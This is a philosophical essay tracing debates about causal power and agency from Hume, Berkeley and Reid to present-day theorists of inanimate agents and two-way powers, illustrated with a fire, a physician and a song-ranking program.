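Hume gives unexercised power a role in his account of the passions. In *Of property and riches*, a section of the second book of the *Treatise*, he explains why wealth makes people proud. He defines riches as the power of acquiring what pleases us. But he has already said that nobody has a power he is not using, which implies that unspent money should give its owner nothing to be proud of. Hume repeats that this claim about power is strictly true, but adds that our passions do not follow it. We are pleased to gain the ability to obtain a pleasure, and uneasy when someone else gains the ability to hurt us.

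Hume gives the example of an unarmed man who passes an enemy wearing a sword. The man does not think he is in the enemy's power, because he knows that fear of the magistrate restrains the enemy as well as a chain would. But he does think he is in the power of a master who can punish or reward him as he pleases without fear of punishment. The only difference Hume finds between the two cases is that experience makes us certain the enemy will not attack, while the master might. For Hume, power over others therefore consists in the possibility or probability that someone will act, as we judge it from experience.

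This departs from the scholastic doctrine of free will, which holds that motives never take away a person's power to act or refrain. Under that doctrine, the enemy could kill the man at any moment. Hume thinks ordinary people treat a strong enough motive as an obstacle, like a locked door. If the master never harms anyone, then strictly speaking, he never had the power to do so, but uncertainty about what he would do was enough to make his subjects uneasy.

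A miser is harder to explain because he delights in having money he has not spent in forty years, though experience gives him no reason to expect the pleasures it could buy. Hume attributes this delight to an illusion. When nothing stops us, we imagine that we could easily will the opposite of what we do will, and so the pleasure seems close.

The account gives conflicting answers about a master so kind that everybody is certain he will never hurt his servants. Nothing deters him from hurting them, so he fits Hume's description of someone with full power. But if we measure power by probability, he has no power to hurt them, because it is not at all probable that he will. Most of us would say the servants are still in his power. If so, the absence of restraint matters more than the probability.

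Hume also imagines statues so well made that they move as their owner wills. He says owning them would give pleasure and pride, but less than the same authority over rational beings would, because the owner could not enjoy comparing his condition with the statues'.

### Whether Hume believed in hidden powers

Hume often writes as if things had powers that we cannot perceive. He says the force that moves the universe is entirely concealed from us, and he refers to the "secret powers" of bodies. Some interpreters, including Galen Strawson and John Wright, conclude that he believed in real powers and denied only that we can know their nature. This is called the sceptical realist reading, or the "New Hume". Strawson points out that Hume thought his definitions of cause imperfect because they mention only things outside the cause. On this reading, the definitions describe causation as we know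 it, not as it is in itself.

Millican's main objection comes from the next section of the *Enquiry*, where Hume argues that human actions are as necessary as the motions of bodies. Human conduct is regular and we constantly predict it, and Hume says regularity and prediction are all we can mean by necessity in bodies. His opponents thought bodies are subject to some stronger necessity from which the will is free, but he replied that they have no idea of any such thing. Millican argues that if Hume believed in that stronger necessity himself, he was agreeing with his opponents. Sceptical realists usually describe a hidden power as a property that would let anyone who knew it deduce the effect. But Hume holds that whatever we can conceive is possible, and that we can always conceive a cause without its effect. Millican counts about thirty unqualified statements of the first principle.

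Beebee denies that the section on liberty and necessity settles the dispute, because it opens by stating that a "necessary force" drives matter. Its language is therefore as mixed as that of the earlier sections, and each side can read it in its usual way. That is a fair point about the wording, but Hume wanted to prove that the same necessity governs minds and bodies. If bodies had hidden powers, the will might lack them, and his opponents could keep their distinction. So Millican has the stronger argument here. He reports that most Hume scholars agree with him, though he is a leading party to the dispute.

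In the *Treatise*, Hume says he is ready to allow that both material and immaterial things may have qualities we know nothing about, and that it would matter little if we called these "power". Don Garrett, whom Beebee quotes, infers that Hume never denied that such qualities exist, only that they are what we mean by "power". This reading fits both the passage and the argument about liberty. It doesn't support reserving power for minds, because Hume allows that material things may have these qualities too.

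### Hume's verdict on the three cases

The fire is a cause by both of Hume's definitions, since heat constantly follows flame and we expect heat when we see a flame. The physician's will is a cause in the same sense. Her hand moves when she wills it to, her patients recover after certain treatments, and she knows both facts only from experience. If she heals a patient, then strictly she had no power to harm him on that occasion, as Hobbes also held. Her patients would still think they were in her power if she could harm them without fear of punishment.

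Hume says that, before we consult experience, "any thing may produce any thing", so the song program can be a cause even though it has no mind. If certain plays regularly follow certain rankings, the rankings cause them. Whether the program has power over the listeners is a separate question. Experience shows that the ranking will probably change what they play, and Hume measures a master's power by probability. But he applies that measure to people whom fear or interest might restrain, and the program has no motives. Like the statues, it could add to the power of an owner whose will it carried out. In this example, though, nobody at the company wanted the listeners' taste to change, so Hume would find a cause and an effect but no one with authority over the listeners.

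## Berkeley and Reid: only a being with a will has active power

Hume found no power in matter or in the will. George Berkeley (1685–1753), who wrote before him, and Thomas Reid (1710–1796), who answered him, both held that only beings with wills really produce changes.

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley argues from the view that nothing exists except minds, which he calls spirits, and the ideas they perceive. On this view, a fire is a collection of ideas, such as a flickering shape, a colour and a feeling of heat. An idea exists only while someone perceives it, so it cannot have features that nobody perceives. When we examine our ideas, we perceive no power or activity in them, so Berkeley concludes that they have none and that one idea can never produce or alter another. But our ideas keep changing, so something must produce the changes, and because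 he denies that matter exists, he concludes that it must be a spirit. He finds that he can call up images in his own mind simply by willing to, and takes this as proof that minds are active. He regards talk of unthinking agents as empty words. When he opens his eyes in daylight, he cannot choose what he will see, so he concludes that another will produces what he sees, and he thinks it is God's.

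This is close to Malebranche's view that God alone acts, but *Thomas Reid on Physical Causation* (Hellewell, 2010) points out that Berkeley leaves human wills with causal power. Berkeley's argument works only if a fire consists of ideas. If the fire exists independently of us, it may have powers that we do not perceive. Hume could also ask whether Berkeley finds anything in his own mind beyond an image that follows his willing it. Berkeley admits that we can have no idea of a spirit, because an idea is inactive and cannot resemble something active. We therefore know spirits only through their effects. Reid, who believed in matter and rejected Berkeley's theory of ideas, says something similar about power.

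### Reid's reply to Hume

Reid was a Scottish minister who became professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow and founded the school of common sense. He set out his theory of power in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), later retitled *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind*.

Reid attacks Hume's copy rule, that every simple idea comes from a matching impression. He objects that nobody has examined every simple idea in the human mind. Newton had taught that a conclusion drawn from observed cases must give way when a contrary case turns up, but Hume uses the rule to dismiss contrary cases without considering them. Reid also denies Hume's claim that reason can never give rise to a new idea. He says that we get the idea of a syllogism from reasoning, and that a being that could not reason would not have it.

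Reid also thinks it doesn't matter that we can define power only by synonyms. Hume himself says that we cannot define pride and humility, though everybody knows what they are. Reid adds that people hold opinions about power, for example that nothing begins to exist without a cause that has power to produce it. Even if this opinion were false, Reid argues, nobody could hold it without having an idea of power. But when Reid quotes Hume's denial that we have any such idea, he leaves out the qualification "after the manner we commonly understand it". Hume could answer that people who voice the opinion do have an idea, but that it comes from their own habit of expectation and they mistake it for an idea of something in the objects.

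In the book's opening chapter, which Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English in Reid's *Active Power in General* (2004), Reid concedes to Hume that we cannot see or touch power and are not conscious of it either. By consciousness he means the mind's immediate knowledge of its own operations, and a power is not an operation. A man who has a stroke in his sleep cannot tell, when he wakes, whether he can still speak just by attending to his own mind, so he has to try. We are conscious of what our minds do, and we infer from this that we have the power to do it.

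Reid thinks such an inference still gives us a conception of power, though a relative one. We have a direct conception of a thing when we know what it is in itself, and a relative conception when we know it only through its properties or its relations to other things. His example is a reader who asks a librarian for the tenth book on the tenth shelf. The librarian learns nothing about the book's author, language or binding, but can pick it out from thousands. We conceive of the power to speak in the same way, through its relation to speaking. Such conceptions can be very exact. Nobody can picture a figure with a thousand equal sides clearly enough to tell it from one with a thousand and one, but a mathematician can prove facts about it by thinking of the number of its sides.

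This is a good reply to the demand for an impression that resembles power, since a relative conception does not have to resemble its object. But to have a relative conception, we must understand the relation. The librarian already knew what it is for a book to be on a shelf, whereas Hume doubts that we understand what it is for a power to produce an effect. Reid therefore also had to explain where we learn what it is to produce something.

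He did so most fully in "Of Power", a short unpublished essay dated 13 March 1792, which Harton (1987) printed in full in *A Study of Reid's Essays on the Active Powers of Man (1788)*. Reid begins with the puzzle that nobody deliberately tries to do something without some belief or hope that it is in his power, so the conception of power seems to come before our earliest deliberate acts and therefore to be innate. He suggests instead that our earliest exertions are instinctive. We make them without knowing what will follow, notice that certain events do follow, and then begin to make them on purpose. Once we know that an event depends on our exertion, we have the conception of a power to produce it.

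On this account, there can be exertion without will. Reid supports this by arguing that the two can occur separately in adults. If I resolve to take a walk in an hour, I have willed something but am not yet exerting myself. Later, while walking, I continue to exert myself even though I am thinking about something else. He also observes that an exertion can be great or small, whereas an act of will has no degrees.

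Hume would object that we find only a regular sequence here, as we do between heat and the melting of ice. Reid answers, in a manuscript in Harton, that if we believed heat had a will to melt ice, we would certainly believe it had a real power to do so, even if we knew nothing about the process. He gives the example of a child who learns that pulling a peg rings a bell. The child is sure he has the power to ring it, though he has no idea how the peg and the bell are connected.

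The example counts against Hume's assumption that anyone aware of a power would understand how it worked. It does not show that the power is real, because the child would be just as sure if a servant behind the wall rang the bell whenever the peg moved. Malebranche thought we are all in this child's position when we move our arms, and Reid never claimed to have proved him wrong.

### The argument for a will

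In the fifth chapter of the first essay, Reid asks whether anything without will and understanding can have active power. *Natural Philosophy and the Use of Causal Terminology* quotes the main passage, and Alvarez (2010), in *Thomas Reid*, gives Reid's reason for connecting power with choice.

1. Our only clear conception of active power comes from the power we find in ourselves to move our bodies and direct our thoughts.
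2. We exert this power only by willing.
3. Willing requires some understanding, because whoever wills must have a conception of what he wills.
4. Without will and understanding, then, we could not exert any active power, and a power that its owner cannot exert is no power.
5. "Power to produce any effect, implies power not to produce it", and we cannot conceive what would settle which of these happens in a being without a will.
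6. So the only active power of which we have a distinct conception can belong only to beings with understanding and will.

Locke had traced the idea of active power to our own acts of will but left open which things have that power. Reid goes further, but he says that the ambiguity of the words and our indirect conception of power should make us "cautious and modest in our determinations". At the end of the chapter he says only that it seems most probable to him that active power belongs to beings with some will and understanding. Alvarez notes that Reid also wavers on whether a two-way power implies a will or only strongly suggests one.

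Reid is firmer in the manuscript, where he calls it evident that a being without a will can have no power. He means power in what he considers the only proper sense of the word, in which we measure a man's power by what he can do if he wills. He also allows a looser sense in which inanimate things have powers.

In the same manuscript Reid considers a rival view from the English philosopher Ralph Cudworth, who believed that God governs matter through "plastic natures", immaterial beings that had active power but no intelligence and that produced plants and animals. Reid objects that a being without intelligence could no more produce a well-contrived work than a chance dance of atoms could. At most, this objection shows that an intelligent being designed the orderly parts of nature, not that the fall of a single stone needs a will behind it.

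### Efficient and physical causes

If only beings with wills produce changes, physics seems to be wrong about almost everything it calls a cause. Reid avoids this result by distinguishing two senses of "cause". An efficient cause is an agent that produces a change by exerting its active power. A physical cause is what natural science discovers, and it produces nothing. In letters to the judge Lord Kames and the physician James Gregory, quoted in *Natural Philosophy and the Use of Causal Terminology*, Reid usually uses "physical cause" to mean a law of nature that covers the event. At other times he uses it to mean a property of matter, or an event that regularly comes before another, and he calls this last sense Hume's notion of cause. Reid argues that a law cannot be an efficient cause because it is "only the rule according to which the efficient cause operates".

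Gravity was his main example. Scientists of his day ascribed a power of attraction to matter, but they also taught that matter is inert and that something external must impress such forces on it. Newton had been accused of bringing back the hidden powers of the Aristotelians. As Hellewell explains, Newton replied that he was not ascribing forces to bodies in the "true and physical sense" when he called gravity a force. He also dismissed the swirling ether, which the followers of Descartes used to explain the motions of the planets, as mere hypothesis. Reid took from Newton the view that physics discovers the laws of nature from particular events and then explains other events by these laws. He says in "Of Power" that a completed physics would contain no conception of a cause.

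Reid therefore agrees with Hume about what we observe. Before experience, he says, we have no more reason to expect heat to melt ice than to expect it to freeze water. But Hume concluded that regular sequence is all we can mean by causation in bodies, while Reid holds that every change also has an efficient cause, even if science never finds it. He regards this as a first principle, a belief that human beings hold by nature and without proof. We could not learn it from experience, because experience shows only what happens, not what must happen. Experience also shows us the cause of fewer than one in a hundred of the changes we see.

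Reid complains that talk of causes leads to misunderstandings, so it is less obvious why scientists should still use it. He thought that early peoples, seeing motion they could not explain, supposed that a soul was at work in it, and that our active verbs for inanimate things go back to this mistake. *Natural Philosophy and the Use of Causal Terminology* suggests that he kept the word because knowing laws gives people much of what they want from knowing causes, by satisfying their curiosity and guiding their actions. For example, a cook can use the knowledge that water boils over a fire without a theory about who or what makes it boil.

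Reid also applied the distinction to human actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* quotes his case of a man who shoots his neighbour dead. The man did not give the ball its velocity, the powder its explosive force, or the flint and steel their power to strike a spark. Reid still counts him as the cause of the death, because anyone who knows that an event depends on his will, and deliberately wills it, "is, in the strictest moral sense, the cause of the event", whatever physical causes contributed.

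The same reasoning applies to the man's own finger. Reid admits that we do not know how willing moves our nerves and muscles, and that unknown agents or instruments may be involved. He concludes that there is some doubt whether we are, strictly speaking, the efficient causes of our bodily movements. He thinks nobody can settle this and that it makes no difference to morality, provided we have power over our wills. Alvarez finds this unsatisfactory because, she says, we are more certain that we can move things than we could be of any theory of action. Reid's admission also weakens the argument for a will, which began from our power to move our own bodies. If we may lack that power in the strict sense, our conception of active power can come only from our power to direct our own wills and thoughts, and Reid suggests that the same doubt may apply even to our thoughts.

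Interpreters disagree about what Reid thought bodies could do. He may have meant only that bodies cannot begin a change, though one billiard ball can still make another move. Hellewell thinks Reid denied that too and was an occasionalist. But in one of the letters Reid says that, for all he knows, a moving body may keep moving because of an inherent property of matter. God would then be the efficient cause because he gave matter that property. This suggests Reid was certain that an intelligent agent is ultimately responsible for the course of nature, but undecided about whether it acts directly.

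### From what we can conceive to what exists

Each part of Reid's argument is open to question. Whether we learn what power is from our own voluntary actions is partly a matter for psychology. Even if we do, it does not follow that only beings with a will have active power. Someone who had seen only wooden chairs would be wrong to conclude that chairs cannot be metal.

Reid foresees this objection. He says he does not understand the claim that a thing can have the power to produce an effect it can neither conceive nor will, just as he would not understand the claim that a lifeless thing feels pain. In making this comparison, he assumes what he needs to prove. We deny that a stone is in pain because pain must be felt, and a stone feels nothing. But it is not obvious that producing a change requires a will, since most people who say that fire heats water have no will in mind. For the comparison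 to work, Reid would have to show that willing is part of the meaning of power, as feeling is part of the meaning of pain.

Reid's own account of relative conceptions makes this harder to defend. He lists the power of a magnet to attract iron and the power of fire to burn wood among the things we conceive relatively, through their effects. If this is enough for a conception of the power to speak, it should also be enough for a conception of the power to burn. He could reply that we know only a regular sequence when fire burns wood, and that some other agent may be producing it. But he allows that unknown agents may also act between our willing and the movement of our limbs, and he does not conclude that we have no power over our limbs.

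Reid also rejects ordinary opinion here, though he defends it elsewhere. When he answers Hume, he says that on matters within everyone's understanding, a philosopher must follow the multitude or look ridiculous. Yet in "Of Power" he acknowledges that ordinary people in every age have believed that heat really melts ice, and he compares this to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Timothy O'Connor, whom *Natural Philosophy and the Use of Causal Terminology* quotes, calls Reid's position repugnant to common sense and uncharacteristic of him. Reid needed a discovery that refuted the belief about heat, as astronomy had refuted the belief about the sun. He thought Newtonian science had provided one by showing that matter is inert, but on his own account that science covers only laws, not what produces anything.

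The claim that power to act implies power not to act has more support from ordinary speech. Reid's manuscript in Harton gives the example of a man with St Vitus's dance, a disease that makes the limbs jerk. Reid observes that we say this man moves necessarily and lacks the power to be at rest, not that he has the power of moving. But this way of talking about people may show only that their powers are usually of a special kind, which they can refrain from exercising. We also naturally say that acid has the power to dissolve metal, though it cannot refrain from doing so. Reid agrees that people say this, so he has to show that only powers of the special kind are real powers.

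It is also unclear whether only a will could settle which of two possible outcomes occurs, since chance might do so if some events in nature have no sufficient cause. Reid would answer that an outcome that merely happens is not in anyone's power. That is plausible, because a person with a two-way power is supposed to control which outcome occurs. Reid's answer also shows that the possibility of both outcomes is not enough for power, and that the argument depends heavily on the idea of control.

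### Animals and moral liberty

Reid thinks active power requires more than a will. In his view, some animals act voluntarily and perhaps even have something like beliefs, but they must follow the strongest impulse of the moment because they have no conception of what they ought to do. People can train them by discipline but cannot govern them by law. Human beings can compare an impulse with their duty or their long-term good, and resist it.

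Reid calls this ability moral liberty. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, he defines it as "a power over the determinations of his own will". It requires enough practical judgement to see that one choice is better than another. Against Hobbes, Reid holds that a man lacks this liberty if his situation or state of mind makes every choice necessary, even if he always does what he wills.

This leaves it unclear whether a dog has active power. If we measure power by what a being can do if it wills, the dog has power to cross the room. Reid's manuscript in Harton applies this measure to any "intelligent or animated Being". If active power is the same as moral liberty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Reid, the dog has none. The most natural solution is to separate power over one's movements from power over one's will, and say that animals have only the former. But then a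 being can have power over a movement even though it could not have willed otherwise, and Hobbes could accept that account of power for humans too.

Reid argues that Hobbes's position is contradictory. We can act only by willing, so if an action is in our power, the willing that leads to it must be too. Otherwise, he says, the end would be in our power but the necessary means would not. His own case of the gunman raises a difficulty, because Reid holds the man responsible for the death even though the expansive force of the powder, a necessary means to it, was not in his power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Gideon Yaffe, answers that Reid's claim covers only means that are themselves the agent's actions. This removes the difficulty, but Hobbes thought that an act of will is the last appetite before we act, and that we do not choose it as we choose an action. The argument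 therefore does not refute him unless we already agree that willing is something we do.

Reid also replies to those who say that our motives determine our choices. He compares a motive to advice, or to a lawyer who argues one side of a case before a judge, who still gives the verdict. His opponents said that the strongest motive always wins, but this tells us nothing if we call a motive strongest because it won. Reid therefore proposes separate tests of strength. The strongest appetite or passion is the one that takes the most effort to resist, and the strongest reason is the one that our duty or real happiness most requires us to follow. By these tests, a person who keeps a promise despite great fear acts on the weaker passion and the stronger reason. This defeats the claim that the strongest motive always wins, but not determinism in general, since a determinist can accept both tests and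 still hold that some combination of character and circumstances settled the choice.

Harton thinks motives also cause trouble for Reid himself. Reid says that as soon as we conceive of our good on the whole, our constitution leads us to desire and pursue it. Harton argues that, if so, people who act on reason cannot do otherwise and so are not free. But Reid also holds that people sometimes see what is best and fail to do it, so he need not treat this inclination as irresistible.

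### The threatened regress

Reid responds to Hobbes's objection that control over the will would require an endless series of acts of will. He says that when the will is free, the person causes its determination, so no earlier act of will is needed.

Alvarez argues that Reid's other views bring the regress back. Reid holds that agents cause their acts of will by exerting active power. He also holds that every exertion of active power requires an act of will, which was his main reason for denying active power to things without wills. Together, these claims require an act of will before every act of will. Reid could make an exception and say that a person can cause an act of will directly, but Alvarez asks why a person could not then cause other changes directly too. The objection is serious because the premise Reid used to deny active power to fire and magnets also creates a problem for his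 account of human action.

A related regress concerns the exertion itself. Reid says that every event has an efficient cause, and that a cause produces its effect by exerting its power. If an exertion is an event, the agent must have caused it by another exertion, and that one by another, and so on. Reid did not discuss this problem, but his interpreters have offered several solutions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares. William Rowe holds that an exertion is an event that no agent could cause, because it is the agent's causing of something else. This stops the regress, but Reid allowed no exceptions to the principle that every event has an efficient cause. O'Connor therefore denies that an exertion is an event. He calls it the relation between the agent and the act of will that the agent brings about.

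Yaffe compares exerting power with trying. When someone tries to commit murder and succeeds, we do not count the trying and the killing as two actions, because the trying is part of the killing. If exerting power is like trying, a successful action contains its exertion, and no separate exertion has to come first. When the attempt fails, the trying is the action. Yaffe's proposal fits the way we count actions and needs no uncaused event. It does not explain how the agent brings about the whole action, but Yaffe accepts this because he thinks the relation between agent and action is basic.

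Alvarez proposes a larger change, dropping the doctrines that matter is inert and that we move our bodies by means of acts of will. A person can then move an arm directly, at will, as embodied creatures do. On her view, the action is the person's causing of the movement, and this causing is not another event that needs a cause. The proposal avoids both regresses and the doubt about whether we move our own limbs. It also rejects the premises from which Reid argued that bodies without minds do nothing. Someone who accepts it can hold both that people are genuine causes of their actions and that fire heats water.

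### Reid on the three cases

For Reid, the fire under the pot has no active power, because it can't refrain from heating the water and has no will with which to exert power. The fire's heat is a physical cause, since the water regularly grows hot in its presence according to a law of nature. Some agent makes the water hot, directly or through others, and Reid thinks this agent ultimately depends on God.

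The physician has active power even when she is not using it. When she heals a patient, she still has the power to harm him, though Hobbes and Hume had to deny this. If she gives him a drug, she does not produce its effect on his body, just as the gunman does not give the powder its force. But she is morally the cause of his recovery, because she knew that it depended on her will and she willed it.

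Like the fire, the song program exerts no power in producing its rankings, which are physical causes of what the listeners see. Reid would probably compare the top of the list to advice, which can influence people's choices but leaves them free to choose something else, so each play would be a listener's own act. The gradual change in everybody's taste would not be anyone's act, because nobody willed it, and Reid writes that "what a Man never willed cannot be imputed to him as his Action."

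Adding a will to the program would not be enough to change this conclusion. Reid imagines a puppet that has understanding and will but no power over what it wills. He says it would be an intelligent machine, subject to the same laws of motion as lifeless matter. He adds that it could not obey an order in the proper sense, because it could not disobey one.

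## Present-day defenders of inanimate agents, and the ability to refrain

Reid denied active power to fire partly because he believed matter is inert. Many philosophers have since given up that belief, and some hold that acids and fires act as truly as people do. Rom Harré and Edward Madden defended such a view in *Causal Powers* (1975). They held that the world contains "powerful particulars", individual things that can produce certain changes because of their natures. On their account, a thing has a power if, in suitable conditions, it will or can do something because of what it is in itself.

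### Acid and zinc

A common example is acid that dissolves zinc. Dilute hydrochloric acid in a bottle on a shelf has the power to dissolve zinc because it contains hydrogen ions, which take electrons from zinc atoms. The zinc then dissolves as ions, and the hydrogen bubbles off as gas. The acid must be strong enough and must touch the metal, so a coat of wax on the zinc would prevent the reaction. When somebody drops in a clean lump of zinc, the acid exercises its power until the zinc or the acid is used up.

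While the bottle stands on the shelf, the acid's power is unexercised in the sense that the acid has the composition that dissolves zinc but no zinc to dissolve, not in the sense that it is holding back. Water on the same shelf isn't dissolving zinc either, but it has no such power, and adding zinc would not give it one. If somebody pours enough alkali into the acid, the acid loses its power because its composition has changed. Hobbes could accept all this chemistry, but at his strictest he would not call the composition a power until the zinc arrived, whereas Harré and Madden consider it a power all along.

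Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, also use the example of acid dissolving zinc to defend a general account of action. They say that to act is to cause an event, so beavers act when they build dams and oxygen acts when it rusts iron. As in Alvarez's later proposal for mending Reid's theory, when a woman raises her arm, her action is her causing a result, the rising of her arm. People easily confuse the action with its result because "a movement of her arm" can mean either that she moves the arm or that the arm moves. The account doesn't mention a will, so it applies equally to the acid, which causes the zinc to dissolve.

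Most philosophers of action start with intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception that explains action in terms of intention, though it adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting with intentional human action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Alvarez and Hyman think that intentional agency is only one kind of agency. A man who drops zinc into acid and the acid that dissolves it are both agents, but only the man can choose whether to use his power, and choose for a reason.

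Richard Taylor argued in 1966 that lifeless matter is always a patient, something acted upon, because only animals, human beings and God move themselves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that "agent" and "patient" do not sort things into two classes, since a boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one. They add that Taylor's division leaves out oaks and kidneys, which are alive but are not animals. Matter looks passive, they say, if we think of sticks and stones, but much less so if we think of acid, radium, a volcano or the sun. Radium is an especially good example because its atoms decay without anything outside setting them off. It therefore seems to begin a change, which Locke thought we never observe in bodies. Reid could still say that nothing controls when an atom decays, but that objection concerns control, not whether matter is inert.

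If people and acids are both agents, a theory of human action has to explain what more human agency involves. Hyman did this in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), where he distinguishes four sides of human agency. The physical side is the causing of change, which we share with the acid. The psychological side concerns desire and intention, the intellectual side concerns acting for reasons, and the ethical side concerns whether an act is voluntary, which bears on whether we can blame the person for it. Hyman thinks earlier theories failed to distinguish these sides by assigning them all to the will. In ordinary cases, one can be present without another. A man who sneezes and blows out a candle causes a change that he did not intend, and a clerk who hands over money at gunpoint acts intentionally and for a reason, but not voluntarily. Reid's claim that the man who shoots his neighbour is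 "in the strictest moral sense" the cause of the death is therefore about the ethical side of agency, and does not imply that the gunpowder did nothing.

One difficulty for the view that acting is causing comes from David-Hillel Ruben, and Bianchi (2024) discusses it in *Causers, Causes, and Doers*. A businesswoman hires a hitman to kill her enemy, and he does. Both seem to have caused the death, but only the hitman killed anyone. If killing is simply causing a death, the businesswoman killed her enemy too. Bianchi answers by distinguishing causes in the wide sense from causers. A cause in the wide sense is anything that made a difference to what happened, including the woman's order and even the manufacture of the gun. A causer is a thing that produces the change by doing something such as pushing, cutting or burning. Bianchi adds that the manner of production matters too, because kicking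 a ball and throwing it are different actions even when the ball travels the same path.

This distinction applies to the song program. In Bianchi's terms only substances can be causers, so the causer is the machine that runs the program, not the program itself. The machine produces the list on the screen, and the listener produces the choice by pressing a button, though the ranking influences that choice. Accepting inanimate agents therefore does not settle what the machine does to people, because much of its effect on them comes through their own actions.

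The wide view of agency remains a minority position. *The Form of Agency*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Noûs*, calls this view Minimalism in its abstract on PhilPeople. The abstract criticises many philosophers for assuming without argument that Minimalism is false. It calls the view very plausible but rejects it in favour of another theory of agency.

### Unexercised powers and withheld powers

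Reid also denied power to acid and fire because he held that a power to produce an effect implies a power not to produce it. This premise could mean only that a thing can have a power without exercising it, which is true of the acid on the shelf. It could also mean that whoever has the power can refrain from exercising it when all the conditions for its exercise are met. The acid cannot do this, because it has to react when it touches clean zinc. Reid's argument needs the second reading, but only the first seems true of power in general.

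Taylor argued, much as Reid had, that an acid cannot be an agent because it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to exercise its power, which is no reason to deny that it has the power. Even people digest food and fight infections without being able to refrain, and we say that a person whose body can no longer do these things has lost a power.

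It is harder to say what withholding a power is. Suppose a physician has a patient in front of her and all the drugs she needs, but does not treat him. Hobbes would say she lacks a strong enough desire to treat him, so her power goes unused for the same sort of reason as the acid's.

Philosophers who reject this answer have two options. They can claim that the physician could have treated the patient even if everything beforehand, including her desires, had been the same. This is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Or they can accept that her desires may settle what she does, but deny that desires are conditions like the presence of a drug. A drug merely makes treatment possible, whereas she exercises her power in response to her wants and reasons, and she could have acted on different ones. This option is compatible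 with determinism, but it implies that her power differs from the acid's in how it works, not in whether its use was open.

On either option, a device with a complicated set of conditions does not withhold anything. If the song program has a rule that removes explicit songs from children's accounts, the program leaves such a song off the list because the account type is another condition for ranking it. The company may have refrained from offering the song, but the program had no power to refrain.

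It is also unclear what, if anything, a power to refrain is a power to do. For Alvarez and Hyman, an act is a causing of an event, so refraining is not an act, even when somebody does it on purpose. They compare a cook who forgets to take a sauce off the stove. His failure may explain why the sauce burned, but they leave open whether he caused it to burn or only let it burn. Similarly, we may hold the physician responsible for not treating her patient although she exercised no power to cause anything.

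### Two-way powers and their critics

The *Introduction* (2026) to an issue of the journal *Philosophy* describes a two-way power as a single, unified power. According to its account, analytic metaphysics neglected the idea for much of the twentieth century, although Anthony Kenny used it in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), and it returned in the 2000s. Kenny treated two-way powers as one class of powers among others, and did not think the idea excluded natural agency. Alvarez and Hyman quote him as saying that we can talk of natural agency and natural powers wherever we can talk of natural kinds, even if the exact agent is often hard to identify.

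E. J. Lowe, in *Personal Agency* (2008), places the two-way power in the will. He holds that we act by willing, and that we are free because we can will an action or not. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), places it in bodily movement and ascribes it to animals as well. An animal with this power settles what happens when it moves, and Steward thinks it could not do so if earlier events had already settled the matter. She therefore needs neither Reid's conception of duty nor Lowe's acts of will. Maria Alvarez, in a 2013 paper, holds that two-way powers are causal and explores how they might be compatible with determinism.

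Thomas Pink denies that two-way powers are causal powers, and the *Introduction* gives his argument. An agent with a two-way power determines the outcome, but which outcome she determines is contingent. When an ordinary cause operates, it either determines its effect, so that nothing else could have followed, or leaves the effect undetermined. No cause determines an effect contingently, so a two-way power is not a causal power. In the same issue, Vanessa Carr replies that no determination of any kind can be contingent. She proposes that the agent's action determines its result without causing it, because the result is part of the action, constitutes it, or is identical to it. Her proposal need not imply determinism, since no earlier event has to determine the result. But it conflicts with Alvarez and Hyman's account, on which a woman who raises her arm causes it to rise.

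Kim Frost has raised a more basic doubt about whether two-way powers are possible. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, presents this doubt as a dilemma. We distinguish powers by what they are powers to do, such as dissolving zinc or rusting iron. A supposed two-way power might be the power to raise one's arm or keep it still. If one description covers both, such as "settling whether the arm goes up", it is a power to do one thing, and so a one-way power. If no description covers both, we seem to have two one-way powers, like those of somebody who can both swim and sing. Either way, appealing to a two-way power has not explained how free agents differ from everything else.

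Steward replies that Frost has assumed one account of two-way powers, and she offers a different one. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward (2022) says that exercising the power of agency implies the possibility of having done otherwise. One could build on this to answer the dilemma by supposing that only raising the arm exercises the power, while keeping it still leaves the power unexercised. The power then has a single description, but differs from the acid's because its holder can leave it unexercised even when every condition for its use is met. This avoids treating refraining as a second product of the power. It does not explain how anything could have such a power, and someone who shares Hobbes's doubts will still ask what settles whether the holder uses it.

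Frost thinks Aristotle's conception of two-way powers is the best in the history of Western philosophy. In a paper for the 2026 issue, Frost argues that Aristotle's view is the only one on which having two contrary exercises is not accidental to the power. The physician's knowledge, for example, explains both exercises. But Frost concludes that such powers have little to do with freedom, so this account doesn't help anyone who wants to use a two-way power to explain freedom.

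If Frost's criticism is right, it is a bigger problem for Reid than for the defenders of inanimate agents. Reid holds that only powers one can refrain from using are active powers, so if such powers are impossible, his view implies that nothing has active power, not even a person. Alvarez and Hyman would lose one way of describing what is special about people, but they could still count acid as an agent when it dissolves zinc.

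### Whether activity is more than regular change

Followers of Hume object that calling the acid active adds nothing once we know that zinc regularly disappears in such liquids, or that this lump of zinc would still be there if nobody had put it in the acid.

Groff (2016), in *Sublating the free will problematic*, uses a child's flipbook to explain the dispute. The drawings seem to run and jump when we flick through the pages, but they are only still pictures in a certain order. "Passivists", a term she adapts from Brian Ellis, think the real world is like this, a succession of states in which nothing does anything. "Anti-passivists" think real doing is more than a succession of states. Groff points out that both sides can use the word "power". A passivist may use it to mean that a thing would change in a certain way under certain conditions, but for Groff a power is a potential to engage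 in activity.

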